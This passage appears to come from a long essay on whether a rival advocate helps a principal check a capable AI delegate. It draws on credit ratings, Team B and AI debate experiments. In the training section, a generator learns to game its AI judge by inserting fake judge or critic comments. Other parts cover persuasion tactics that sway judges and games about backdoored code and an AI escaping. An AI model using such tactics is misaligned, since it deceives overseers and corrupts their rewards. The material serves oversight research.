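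Fitch did not choose its industries at random, and it might have grown fastest where ratings were already getting worse. Becker and Milbourn tried to rule this out by predicting its later growth from its share in 1995. But Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries. The evidence that Fitch made ratings more generous is disputed, but neither study suggests that it made them stricter.

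### Who pays and who chooses the adviser

Becker and Milbourn suggest two reasons why competition helped with analysts and not with ratings. Investors pay indirectly for the analysts' recommendations they use, but companies pay for their own ratings, so a company that can hire another agency can put pressure on the ones it already uses. Investors also learn within a year whether an earnings forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it. An agency's main reason to be accurate is therefore its reputation, which is worth less if a rival will take some of its future business anyway.

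If it matters who pays, a rival paid by investors should do better than Fitch. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, studied one such rival, Egan-Jones. After Egan-Jones began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more to changes in its credit risk. Xia attributes this to S&P's concern for its reputation.

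In *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, Qin and Zhou (2025) found that S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, though Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often. If S&P was also more accurate when Egan-Jones entered, then a less accurate rival improved the work of a more accurate one. That would be encouraging for a principal whose only check on a capable AI delegate is a weaker critic. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to rate and when, so the improvement in S&P's ratings may partly reflect that choice.

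Having investors pay for credit ratings fails to keep the ratings accurate when the investors want high ones. American life insurers must hold more capital against riskier bonds, and regulators judge the risk by the bond's rating. In 2017 the regulators proposed new capital charges that would raise the requirement more for some insurers than for others. *Market Knows Best* (Drexler and Polacek, 2026) found that the insurers that stood to lose most turned more heavily to private ratings, which only the paying investor sees. Life insurers' holdings of bonds with such ratings grew tenfold, to $478 billion in 2025. Investment-grade bonds with private ratings defaulted more often than those with public ratings, a gap equal to about three steps on the rating scale.

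A principal should therefore ask what the person who pays for the rival wants to hear. If the company that sells an AI delegate also chooses and pays for its critic, the critic is in Fitch's position. A principal who pays for the critic herself avoids that problem only if she wants the truth more than permission to go ahead.

### Courts

Courts are the best-known example of opposed advocacy, but their records provide little evidence about whether it finds the truth. Some countries rely mainly on lawyers to find and present evidence and others rely more on judges, though most mix the two to some extent. Nobody assigned these procedures at random, and the countries also differ in who sits on juries, how much legal aid they provide, when prosecutors bring charges and how often defendants plead guilty.

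A larger problem is that courts have no equivalent of an earnings announcement to show whether their verdicts were right. Suppose two countries each convict 10,000 people. One wrongly convicts 300 of them and later discovers a tenth of its mistakes, so its records show 30. The other wrongly convicts 100 and discovers half, so its records show 50. The second country has the better courts but the worse record, because it discovers a larger share of its mistakes. Counts of successful appeals have the same defect, because they depend on who may appeal and on what grounds.

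Field comparisons of adversarial and inquisitorial courts are therefore weak evidence for either system. In their courtroom experiments, Block and colleagues could tell which procedure revealed more hidden facts only because they had hidden the facts themselves.

### Multiple advocacy

Officials who advise a president also compete, whether or not anyone wants them to. Departments may defend their own programmes and hold back information that helps a rival. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, proposed turning these conflicts into a managed debate. He required three things of the executive:

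- There must be an advocate for each option worth considering.
- Advocates with less of what effective advocacy takes must get help, so that the debate isn't decided by who has more of it.
- Someone must watch for failures in the process and correct them before they affect the decision.

Someone has to manage the debate between advocates. *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* contrasts multiple advocacy with ordinary bureaucratic politics, in which nobody is responsible for keeping the argument balanced. If no department favours an option, the executive may have to bring in an outside advocate for it.

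George's advocates come from different parts of the government, so many already believe in what they argue for. In Che and Kartik's model, believing in their position makes advisers search harder.

Evidence that the method works is modest. *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making* (2002), a review that George co-wrote, concluded that practices associated with multiple advocacy had helped uncover avoidable errors. It also noted that governments had applied the method unevenly, which made it hard to evaluate. Presidents who invite disagreement may also be more careful in other ways, and nobody can observe how the same decision would have turned out without the debate.

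### Team B

In 1976 the American government tried a more direct contest. Intelligence analysts wrote an official estimate of Soviet military strength each year, and some of the president's outside advisers thought it understated the threat. They wanted independent experts to write a competing assessment from the same secret data. William Colby, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), had refused in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993). Military Wiki's *Team B* quotes his objection that an improvised group was unlikely to produce a more thorough assessment than the whole intelligence community. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment.

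Militarist Monitor's *Team B Strategic Objectives Panel* lists the subjects of the three outside panels as low-altitude air defence, the accuracy of long-range missiles, and Soviet strategic policy and objectives. The panel on objectives, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, became known as Team B. It had access to the evidence, and its members did not work for the agency it was checking. But they had all argued for years that the Soviet threat was serious. A critic quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* thought this choice of members had doomed the exercise.

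The contest also lost its intended judge when someone leaked Team B's conclusions to the press in 1976, an election year. In a letter issued with that year's estimate, the CIA director wrote that it was too early to judge the experiment but that the leaks concerned him deeply. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978) examined the affair, and some members attached separate views.

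Later evidence about Soviet weapons went against Team B. The team expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the real number was less than half of that. Team B also found no sign that the Soviet navy had a way to detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that the navy might have deployed one in secret. It treated the lack of evidence as a cause for concern, when the simpler explanation was that no such system existed.

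A 1989 CIA review found that the official analysts had been wrong too, because their estimates from 1974 to 1986 overstated how fast the Soviet Union would modernise its long-range nuclear forces. Team B argued that the threat was greater than the official estimates suggested, so it pushed in the direction in which they were already wrong. Nobody appointed a panel that thought the threat was smaller, although one would have been more useful.

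It is harder to say who was right about what Soviet leaders intended. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends some of Team B's criticisms of method, such as the complaint that analysts looked at each Soviet weapons programme in isolation. Pipes, in *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth*, described the episode as one reason American strategic thinking changed. Team B's critics agree that it was influential, though its influence did not depend on whether its forecasts were accurate.

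### What the rivals needed

A rival needs information that the party it is checking cannot withhold. Becker and Milbourn point out that Moody's and S&P rate nearly all public corporate bonds in the United States whether or not the issuer pays, because they can work from published accounts. But issuers of more complicated securities, such as bundles of mortgages, can avoid an unwelcome rating by refusing to supply the data.

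The rival must also be independent of the party it is checking and of anyone who wants a particular answer. Fitch depended on the companies it rated. Team B was independent of the CIA, but its members' views on the main question were known in advance. A principal will learn little from the objections of a critic chosen because it always objects.

George's demand for comparable resources is plausible, but these cases hardly test it, because none of the studies measured what would have happened if a rival had had more money or staff. Whitney worked for a smaller brokerage than many of her competitors, and one accurate report was enough. The improvement after Estimize arrived was greater where its forecasts were better, which suggests that competence matters.

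Finally, someone has to be able to act on what the rival finds. Until January 2026, American insurance regulators had to accept the rating that a recognised agency gave a bond, so a critic who proved a rating wrong could not have changed the capital charge. Regulators can now contest a rating that they consider unreasonable.

### What the records leave open

The brokerage mergers come closest to a controlled experiment, but they mostly show what happens when a company covered by many analysts loses one. They do not show what a first rival adds to a single adviser. Becker and Milbourn describe a study of agencies that rate insurance companies, in which the entry of a second agency improved the ratings. But a rating agency chooses which markets to enter, and governments usually create a Team B because someone already doubts the official answer.

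All the advisers in these cases were also about as able as their rivals and many of the people they advised. An investor who doubted an analyst could read the company's accounts, and a senator could hire another expert. No principal in these records relied on an adviser whose reasoning no one else could follow.

Competition had its clearest benefits where the truth came out quickly. Analysts who faced competition from Estimize improved only their short-term forecasts, which investors could check within months. There is no set date for checking whether a minister was right to close a bridge.

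## Experiments with AI advocates before human and AI judges

Unlike courts, researchers who test AI advocates know the right answers in advance. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one AI system argues for an answer unopposed. In most experiments they assign the consultant's answer at random, so it argues for a false one half the time. A real delegate may be honest more often, which would make consultancy harder for debate to beat.

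### Debates about a hidden text

The earliest experiments used people as advocates and posed hard questions about long texts. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a text wrote one argument for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. The arguments did not help judges who had not read the whole text. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments, but judges still did about as well without any arguments. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues got a better result by hiding the text, a science fiction story, from the judge. Each debater could reveal short quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time after a debate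 between people and 74 per cent after hearing a single human consultant. When the AI model GPT-4 argued instead, debate was no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used AI advocates in the same kind of test, and human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker AI models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was assigned a side at random. But when the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate added little to what the judge could do alone, and it could even lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Debate therefore helped mainly by bringing out facts from a text the judge could not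 read, through quotations that worked like provable evidence.

### People judging unfamiliar science

In October 2026 Carro and colleagues reported a test with no hidden text. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. The true statement was that the policy restricted an existing market, and the false one was that it amounted only to exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three turns of at most 100 words. Each of the 507 participants judged a single case, before and after the arguments. About half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

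| Arrangement | Right before the arguments | Right after them | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote of a group after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
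| The same, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Only the gains in the debate row and the two voting rows are statistically significant. Debate corrected more beliefs than it damaged, while consultancy corrected about as many as it damaged.

The result is weaker evidence for debate than the 16-point rise suggests. After debate, 53 of 92 judges were correct, compared with 39 of 80 after consultancy, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups this small. The debate group also started below 50 per cent on a question with two possible answers, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50 per cent if every judge had lost confidence and tossed a coin. A score of 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than that. The experiment gives good reason to think that debate leads people to give up false beliefs, but weaker reason to think that it leads them to true ones.

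The voting results have a similar explanation. Carro and colleagues found the largest gains among groups that voted, but those groups also started with low accuracy. Individual judges in much the same data were right about 61 per cent of the time after the debate, so pooling their votes added between one and four percentage points. The experiment detected no gain from discussion.

The judges' own confidence was more useful. When Carro and colleagues kept only judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75 per cent were right. Only 28 per cent of judgments met this threshold, so a principal who relied on it would need another way to settle almost three quarters of her questions.

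### AI models as judges

The same debates gave mixed results when the judge was an AI model. The table shows these results for models that were not told what to believe.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

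Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, are statistically significant. Debate did not beat consultancy for Claude Sonnet 4, the only model that Carro and colleagues tested with both methods. Unlike the human participants, these judges mostly knew the answers already, probably from their training data. Debate could add little to what they knew, and it exposed them to a fluent argument for the wrong answer.

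Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief about each topic, so that some would start out wrong. Debate tended to push Claude Sonnet 4 further in the direction it already leaned. Its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 per cent with the true belief and fell from 13 to 8 per cent with the false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded better, with its accuracy rising from 4 to 20 per cent when it was given the false belief. However, the instructions told the models both to answer from an assigned point of view and to change their minds if the reasons were good enough. A model that stuck to its false belief may only have been following the first instruction, so these results are weaker evidence of stubbornness than the results for people.

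Juries of AI models did worse than juries of people. Panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not reliably benefit from the debates. Letting the copies talk to each other could lower their accuracy, which fell from 49 to 44 per cent when they had to reach a consensus. In panels where most members started with the true belief, it fell from 93 to 82 per cent.

The cause was conformity. In three-member panels without a consensus rule, 25 per cent of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8 per cent of judges in the majority. Across such panels, minority judges who were right changed their answer more often than those who were wrong (26 per cent compared with 18 per cent), even though the correct ones were more confident on average.

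The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models, where discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent. But each judge in the mixed panels was also given invented traits, such as an age and a background, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the different models from that of the different characters. With a homogeneous panel, a principal does better to collect separate verdicts and count them.

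### Judges who already hold a strong view

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judges with firm opinions. They recruited 34 people who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it, and asked them to assess specific claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones. Copies of GPT-4o argued over three rounds, and the judges could question them.

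| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy was larger for mainstream judges (15 points) than for sceptics (5 points). The table shows that debate improved both groups by the same 7 points. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges somewhat better. The advantage among sceptics is also small enough that it could be due to chance.

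The advocates had scientific sources to quote, so the judges could learn facts from them, as in the experiments with a hidden text. This may explain why debate helped a small AI judge, Qwen2.5-7B, but lowered the accuracy of small models in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Qwen2.5-7B was right 71 per cent of the time after debate, 19 percentage points more than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues found that GPT-4o was a more accurate judge than people, at up to 78.5 per cent, when they gave it the demographic profile and beliefs of a human participant. But GPT-4o was also the debater, so this did not test a weak judge with strong advocates.

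Their data also show how honest a single adviser has to be before a rival stops being worth having. The breakdown by the consultant's side gives these results:

| What the judge heard | Judge right at the end |
|---|---|
| A consultant arguing for the truth | 84% |
| A consultant arguing for a falsehood | 37% |
| A debate | 70% |

If the consultant argues for the truth with probability h, and judges respond as they did in the experiment, the judge is right with probability 0.84h + 0.37(1 − h). This equals 0.70, the judge's accuracy with two competing advocates, when h is about 0.7. If the consultant is honest nine times in ten, the judge would be right 79 per cent of the time by listening to it alone, and adding a rival would lower her accuracy by 9 percentage points.

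The comparison changes if the delegate chooses when to lie. When it lies, she is right 37 per cent of the time without a rival and 70 per cent with one. A delegate with its own aims would lie on the questions where its interests and hers differ most, which are the ones she most needs to get right. A rival therefore makes her somewhat less accurate on ordinary questions but protects her on the few where the delegate would mislead her.

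A judge cannot count on the truth being more convincing than a falsehood. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that when people had little confidence in their first answer, AI models persuaded them equally well of true and false claims. False claims were less persuasive than true ones only when people were already confident of the truth. But 45 per cent of the answers that people gave with at least 90 per cent confidence were wrong. The truth also had a smaller advantage when an AI model tried to persuade people than when a person did, perhaps because the models were more persuasive in general.

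More skilful advocates seem to widen the gap between debate and consultancy. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. Michael and colleagues found that their human advocates, who were more skilled than GPT-4, produced better judgments in debate and worse ones in consultancy. Many errors in the human debates happened because the honest side missed important evidence, which a better debater would do less often. In consultancy, just over half of the errors happened because the consultant kept relevant evidence from the judge, which a better consultant would do more often.

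### Rhetoric that moves the verdict

Skill can also go into manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether an advocate can win votes without improving its evidence. They took four detective stories with known culprits and had AI models argue over six turns, one accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Both sides worked from the same facts. Liu and colleagues then rewrote one side's arguments to use one of four tactics:

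- anchoring, which plants an early impression that later evidence has to overcome;
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options;
- technical or legal jargon that adds no substance;
- sheer length.

Each of 369 people judged one debate and earned a bonus for naming the culprit. The tactics moved verdicts towards the side that used them by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Liu and colleagues manipulated accusations against guilty and innocent suspects equally often, so this shift did not depend on which side was right. If judges would otherwise have split evenly, a side using such a tactic would win about 59 per cent of the time.

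The separate estimates ran from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but the experiment was too small to establish an effect for any single tactic. Liu and colleagues also kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI models towards the manipulated side and moved none away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of tactics that passed this filter. An advocate trained against an AI judge would learn to select tactics in roughly the same way. A random sample of jargon-filled arguments might have a smaller effect.

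Only 30 per cent of judges correctly said which side was using a tactic, and 11 per cent identified the tactic. Judges who spotted the side using a tactic chose that side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who did not. People who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for people who gave other reasons, such as motive. Liu and colleagues suggest trying checklists that direct judges to the evidence, though more careful readers may be better at both using evidence and reaching the right verdict.

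Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the advocate for the truth spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. Those figures average 52 per cent, so people judging these debates did little better than guess. The difference may not be due to speaking order, because each story kept the same order throughout, and the culprits in the two stories where the truth went first may have been easier to identify. A principal can guard against an order effect by having the advocates submit their arguments at the same time, or by showing the arguments to different judges in different orders.

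Liu and colleagues instructed only one side at a time to use these tactics. The effects might have cancelled if both sides had used the same ones, but an honest advocate that refused to use them would be at a disadvantage. Because the advocates were following instructions, the experiment does not show that models would discover the tactics on their own.

### A critic that checks the answer

Scientific facts and detective stories are poor tests of whether a rival helps a judge follow reasoning. Elasky and colleagues used harder problems, in which the judge can see everything but may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. They chose 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require the solver to infer a rule from example grids. A strong model, the *proposer*, gives an answer and defends it. A *critic*, which is a copy of the same model, says whether it agrees and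 why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct. The comparison case is a form of consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer without a critic. This is a fairer baseline than the usual consultancy because the proposer is not made to argue for an answer it thinks is false.

Elasky and colleagues scored the judges by *macro-F1*, the average of one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones. A judge who approves everything scores poorly on this measure. If 70 per cent of answers are correct, such a judge is right 70 per cent of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

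The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, how much debate improved the judge's score, and how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate, points | Judge checked for itself, consultancy / debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | 14.0 | 99% / 98% |
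| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% / 13% | 14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% / 29% | 15.7 | 100% / 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | 1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate clearly helped the judge in the top three rows and made no detectable difference in the bottom two. The gap in ability between debater and judge does not explain the split. The larger models in the top row and the gpt-oss row were each about nine points better than their judges at solving the problems, but only the judge in the top row benefited. Every model was better at checking answers than at producing them, so having a critic with that advantage was not enough for debate to help.

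Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions that separate the successful pairings from the failed ones. The critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the answer. In one failed pairing the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and in the other it was only 0.7 points better. The judge must also check the critic's claims. The gpt-oss judge did its own checking in 82 per cent of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31 per cent after a debate, when it mostly summarised what the two sides had said.

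The gains came mainly from fewer *false positives*, cases where the judge approves a wrong answer. Where debate helped, it cut the false positive rate by 7.3 to 10 percentage points, while judges rejected correct answers about as often as before. A proposer's explanation helps a judge recognise a correct answer, but it also makes a wrong one look better. The critic supplied a reason to doubt, such as an input on which the program fails or a grid that does not fit the supposed rule. False positives matter most when developers use the verdicts to train the proposer, because approving a wrong answer rewards flawed work, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

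Almost all of the gain came from the critic's opening statement. In 94 to 99 per cent of cases, a judge who read only the proposer's answer and the critic's first response gave the same verdict as a judge who read the full debate. Generating an answer, getting one independent critique and then judging therefore works about as well as a full debate and takes less computation. A right of reply may still deter lies, as in Krishna and Morgan's model, but Elasky and colleagues' models had no stake in the verdict, so their experiment could not show this.

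The critic also differed from a treasury that wants every budget cut, because it could agree with the proposer and often did. It erred mostly by approving wrong answers and rarely by inventing faults, so a judge who believed its objections was usually right. An advocate that gains from every successful objection would have reason to invent more faults. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a competent second opinion helps than that opposed interests do.

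The two conditions are a well-supported guess, since they rest on only five pairings. A measure unrelated to the gains would still rank the two failures below the three successes one time in ten, and Elasky and colleagues compared more than one candidate measure, which makes a chance match more likely. Both conditions failed on the same pairings, so the data cannot show whether either would be enough alone. The puzzles were also harder than the programming problems, and both puzzle pairings were among the successes. A simpler prompt for the judge cut the improvement in the top row from 14.0 points to 7.3.

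### What happens as the gap in ability grows

A principal whose delegate keeps improving needs to know how far these results extend. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how oversight changes with the difference in ability between overseer and overseen. They used *Elo ratings*, a scoring system from chess in which the probability that a player rated E₁ beats one rated E₂ is

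1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)).

Engels and colleagues gave each model a general rating, based on which of two models' answers people preferred. On such a scale, a player rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. They also gave each model separate ratings for overseeing and for evading oversight in four games, then estimated the overseer's chance of success against a model whose general rating was 400 points higher.

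| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AI systems argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a deliberate flaw in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, at 51.7 per cent, but a judge who guessed at random would win half of the debates and almost none of the other games. The judge therefore gains almost nothing from the arguments. Engels and colleagues expect the debate rate to settle near 50 per cent as the gap widens, and the other rates to keep falling.

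These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks one slightly stronger than itself, which then checks a stronger one. The chain works only if every check succeeds. If two checks each succeeded 72 per cent of the time, both would succeed only 52 per cent of the time.

The trend behind the debate figure is more encouraging. In debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, models with higher general ratings were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. Engels and colleagues expected this, because each debater faces an opponent working against it. A judge built specially for oversight might therefore be able to oversee much more persuasive debaters. In the backdoor game, by contrast, stronger models were much better at producing working sabotage but only slightly better as overseers. Debate results also varied by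 task, and on one set of yes-or-no questions stronger judges did hardly better than weaker ones.

The models in that study were instructed to deceive, which may differ from deceiving for reasons of their own. Carro and colleagues, comparing their results with those of Kenton and colleagues, tentatively suggest that debate may work best when the judge is somewhat weaker than the debaters, rather than nearly equal or much weaker. That would explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open models did not benefit, but not why the human judges did, since they were probably furthest behind the debaters. The strongest advocates in any of these experiments were Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Developers have since released more capable models, and nobody has measured whether a weak judge can still use the arguments of the best systems of autumn 2026.

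### Two checks before relying on a rival

Elasky and colleagues recommend an audit before anyone uses a critic to grade a model's work, and the other experiments suggest how to extend it. The principal first collects questions that resemble the ones she will face and whose answers she already knows. She then has the judge and the rival separately rule on the delegate's answers. If the rival does no better than the judge, adding it is unlikely to help, and in a debate it may confuse a judge who was already right.

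She also has to find out how the judge handles objections. She can read a sample of the judge's explanations and count how many include a check of its own, as Elasky and colleagues did. More directly, she can slip in objections she knows are false. A judge who checks them will reject most of them, while a judge who relies on the rival's word will accept them about as often as true ones. Adding jargon or extra length to some of the false objections would test for the weakness that Liu and colleagues found. The same test works for human judges.

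The audit needs many questions. If the judge and the rival are each right about 70 per cent of the time, then in the worst case a sample of 1,000 questions gives the difference in their accuracy to within about 4 points, and a sample of 100 only to within about 13. The questions must also resemble the real ones, because a critic that is better than the judge at finding bugs may be no better at assessing a bridge. A software company can collect thousands of programs with known faults, but a transport ministry would need old inspection reports that engineers later proved right or wrong, and it may have only a few dozen.

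## Experiments that train AI systems to win arguments

Most AI advocates in debate experiments argue with whatever skill their general training gave them, but developers can train them further by rewarding them for winning. This training makes any behaviour that earned a high reward more common, while the judge usually stays the same. If the judge tends to accept a certain kind of wrong answer, the model is likely to learn to give it, because fooling the judge is often easier than solving the problem. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means raising the reward by exploiting errors in how the developer measures it.

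*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) gives a simple example with no opponent. The experiment trained language models on school-level maths problems, using the verdicts of an AI judge without an answer key as the reward. It suppressed the models' reasoning to keep their accuracy low. The share of answers the judge passed rose from about 72 to 94 per cent, although the models got no better at maths. This inflation disappeared when the reward came from comparing each answer with the correct one.

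A rival could prevent this by pointing out errors the judge misses. But training the rival on the same verdicts also teaches it how to fool the judge. So a rival that helps the judge before training may stop helping after it.

### The first trained debaters

An attempt in 2023 to train debaters produced no significant gain in accuracy. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small open model, Llama 3 8B, to win debates, which raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points. The judge was a version of GPT-4 Turbo that they had adjusted to match human verdicts. As in the debates run by Michael and colleagues, it saw only the parts of a story that the debaters quoted. Training consultants in the same way, with no opponent, did not raise the judge's accuracy.

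Arnesen and colleagues also tested how much of debate's advantage came from the exchange of arguments.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| Two consultants for opposite answers, judged separately | 72% |
| The same two consultants, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Hearing both sides accounted for seven of the nine points between the top and bottom rows, even though neither consultant saw what the other had written. One-round debates were also as useful to the judge as two-round ones. The trained debaters seem to have helped mainly by supplying more evidence, since they quoted almost twice as many words from the story as they had before training. The consultants learned to repeat themselves, and 98 per cent of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first.

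The debaters' skills also carried over to another judge. Debaters who did well before the trained judge tended to do well before an ordinary version of GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had learned the weaknesses of one particular judge. But the debaters could improve by finding better quotations, which the judge knew were genuine. They could not improve this way if the judge had already seen all the material but could not understand it.

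### A generator, a critic and a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested that harder case at Google DeepMind. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the rewards. They used maths problems similar to those in a competition for strong American school students. Each round of training had the following steps:

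1. The *generator*, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, thinks in private and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model in a different role, reads the solution, thinks in private and writes a short critique.
3. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward r is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
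5. The training algorithm updates the model in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

Working alone, the judge solved about 67 per cent of the problems. The generator started slightly below that and soon did better. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained one set of generators on the judge's votes with no critic, and another generator on the true answers. The debates used the true answers only to measure the results.

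| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% | 3 |
| Judge, after a critique | 74.7% | 4 |
| True answers | 77.3% | 1 |

Kenton and colleagues say that debate recovered 45 per cent of the performance gap between training on the judge alone and training on true answers. Debate gained 2.1 of the 4.7 points in that gap, so the generator solved about two more problems in every hundred than it did when trained on the judge alone.

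The 45 per cent figure is rough because the result for true answers comes from a single run. If the real accuracy of the generator in that run were 75.9 per cent, the lower end of its 95 per cent interval, debate would have recovered about 65 per cent of the gap. The intervals are also too narrow, because they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues needed the true answers to find each peak, so a developer without those answers could not know when to stop training.

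For that reason, they put more weight on the results after the peak. Without a critic, accuracy fell as training went on, while the reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy levelled off about 40 per cent of the way through training and stayed there.

### How the judge's reliability changed

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts bear no relation to the truth. Let A be the number of correct answers the judge approves, B the correct answers it rejects, C the wrong answers it approves and D the wrong answers it rejects. Then

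coefficient = (AD − BC) / √((A + C)(A + B)(D + C)(D + B)).

Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge approves 65 of these and 10 of the wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63. If the generator learns to write so persuasively that the judge approves 69 correct answers and 25 wrong ones, the coefficient falls to 0.29. The generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.94, although it solves no more problems.

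In the experiment, the judge's reliability fell steadily without a critic and lasted much longer with one. The generator that faced no critic learned to insert text in its solutions disguised as comments from the judge or critic. It did this in about 90 per cent of solutions 30 per cent of the way through training, and in almost all by 60 per cent. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The generator that faced a critic did not learn to do this, though it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

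Tricks of this kind spread quickly because one trick can work on every problem, while mathematical skills are more specific. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the generators overfitted much more when trained on true answers than when trained on the judge's votes. They concluded that learning to convince a judge carries over to new problems more easily than learning mathematics.

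Slower training may explain part of debate's advantage. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions. A model that learns more slowly takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. However, when they matched generators and critics from different stages of training, both seemed to have stopped improving well before the end, which makes slower training a less likely explanation.

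### Weaker judges, rebuttals and orders to mislead

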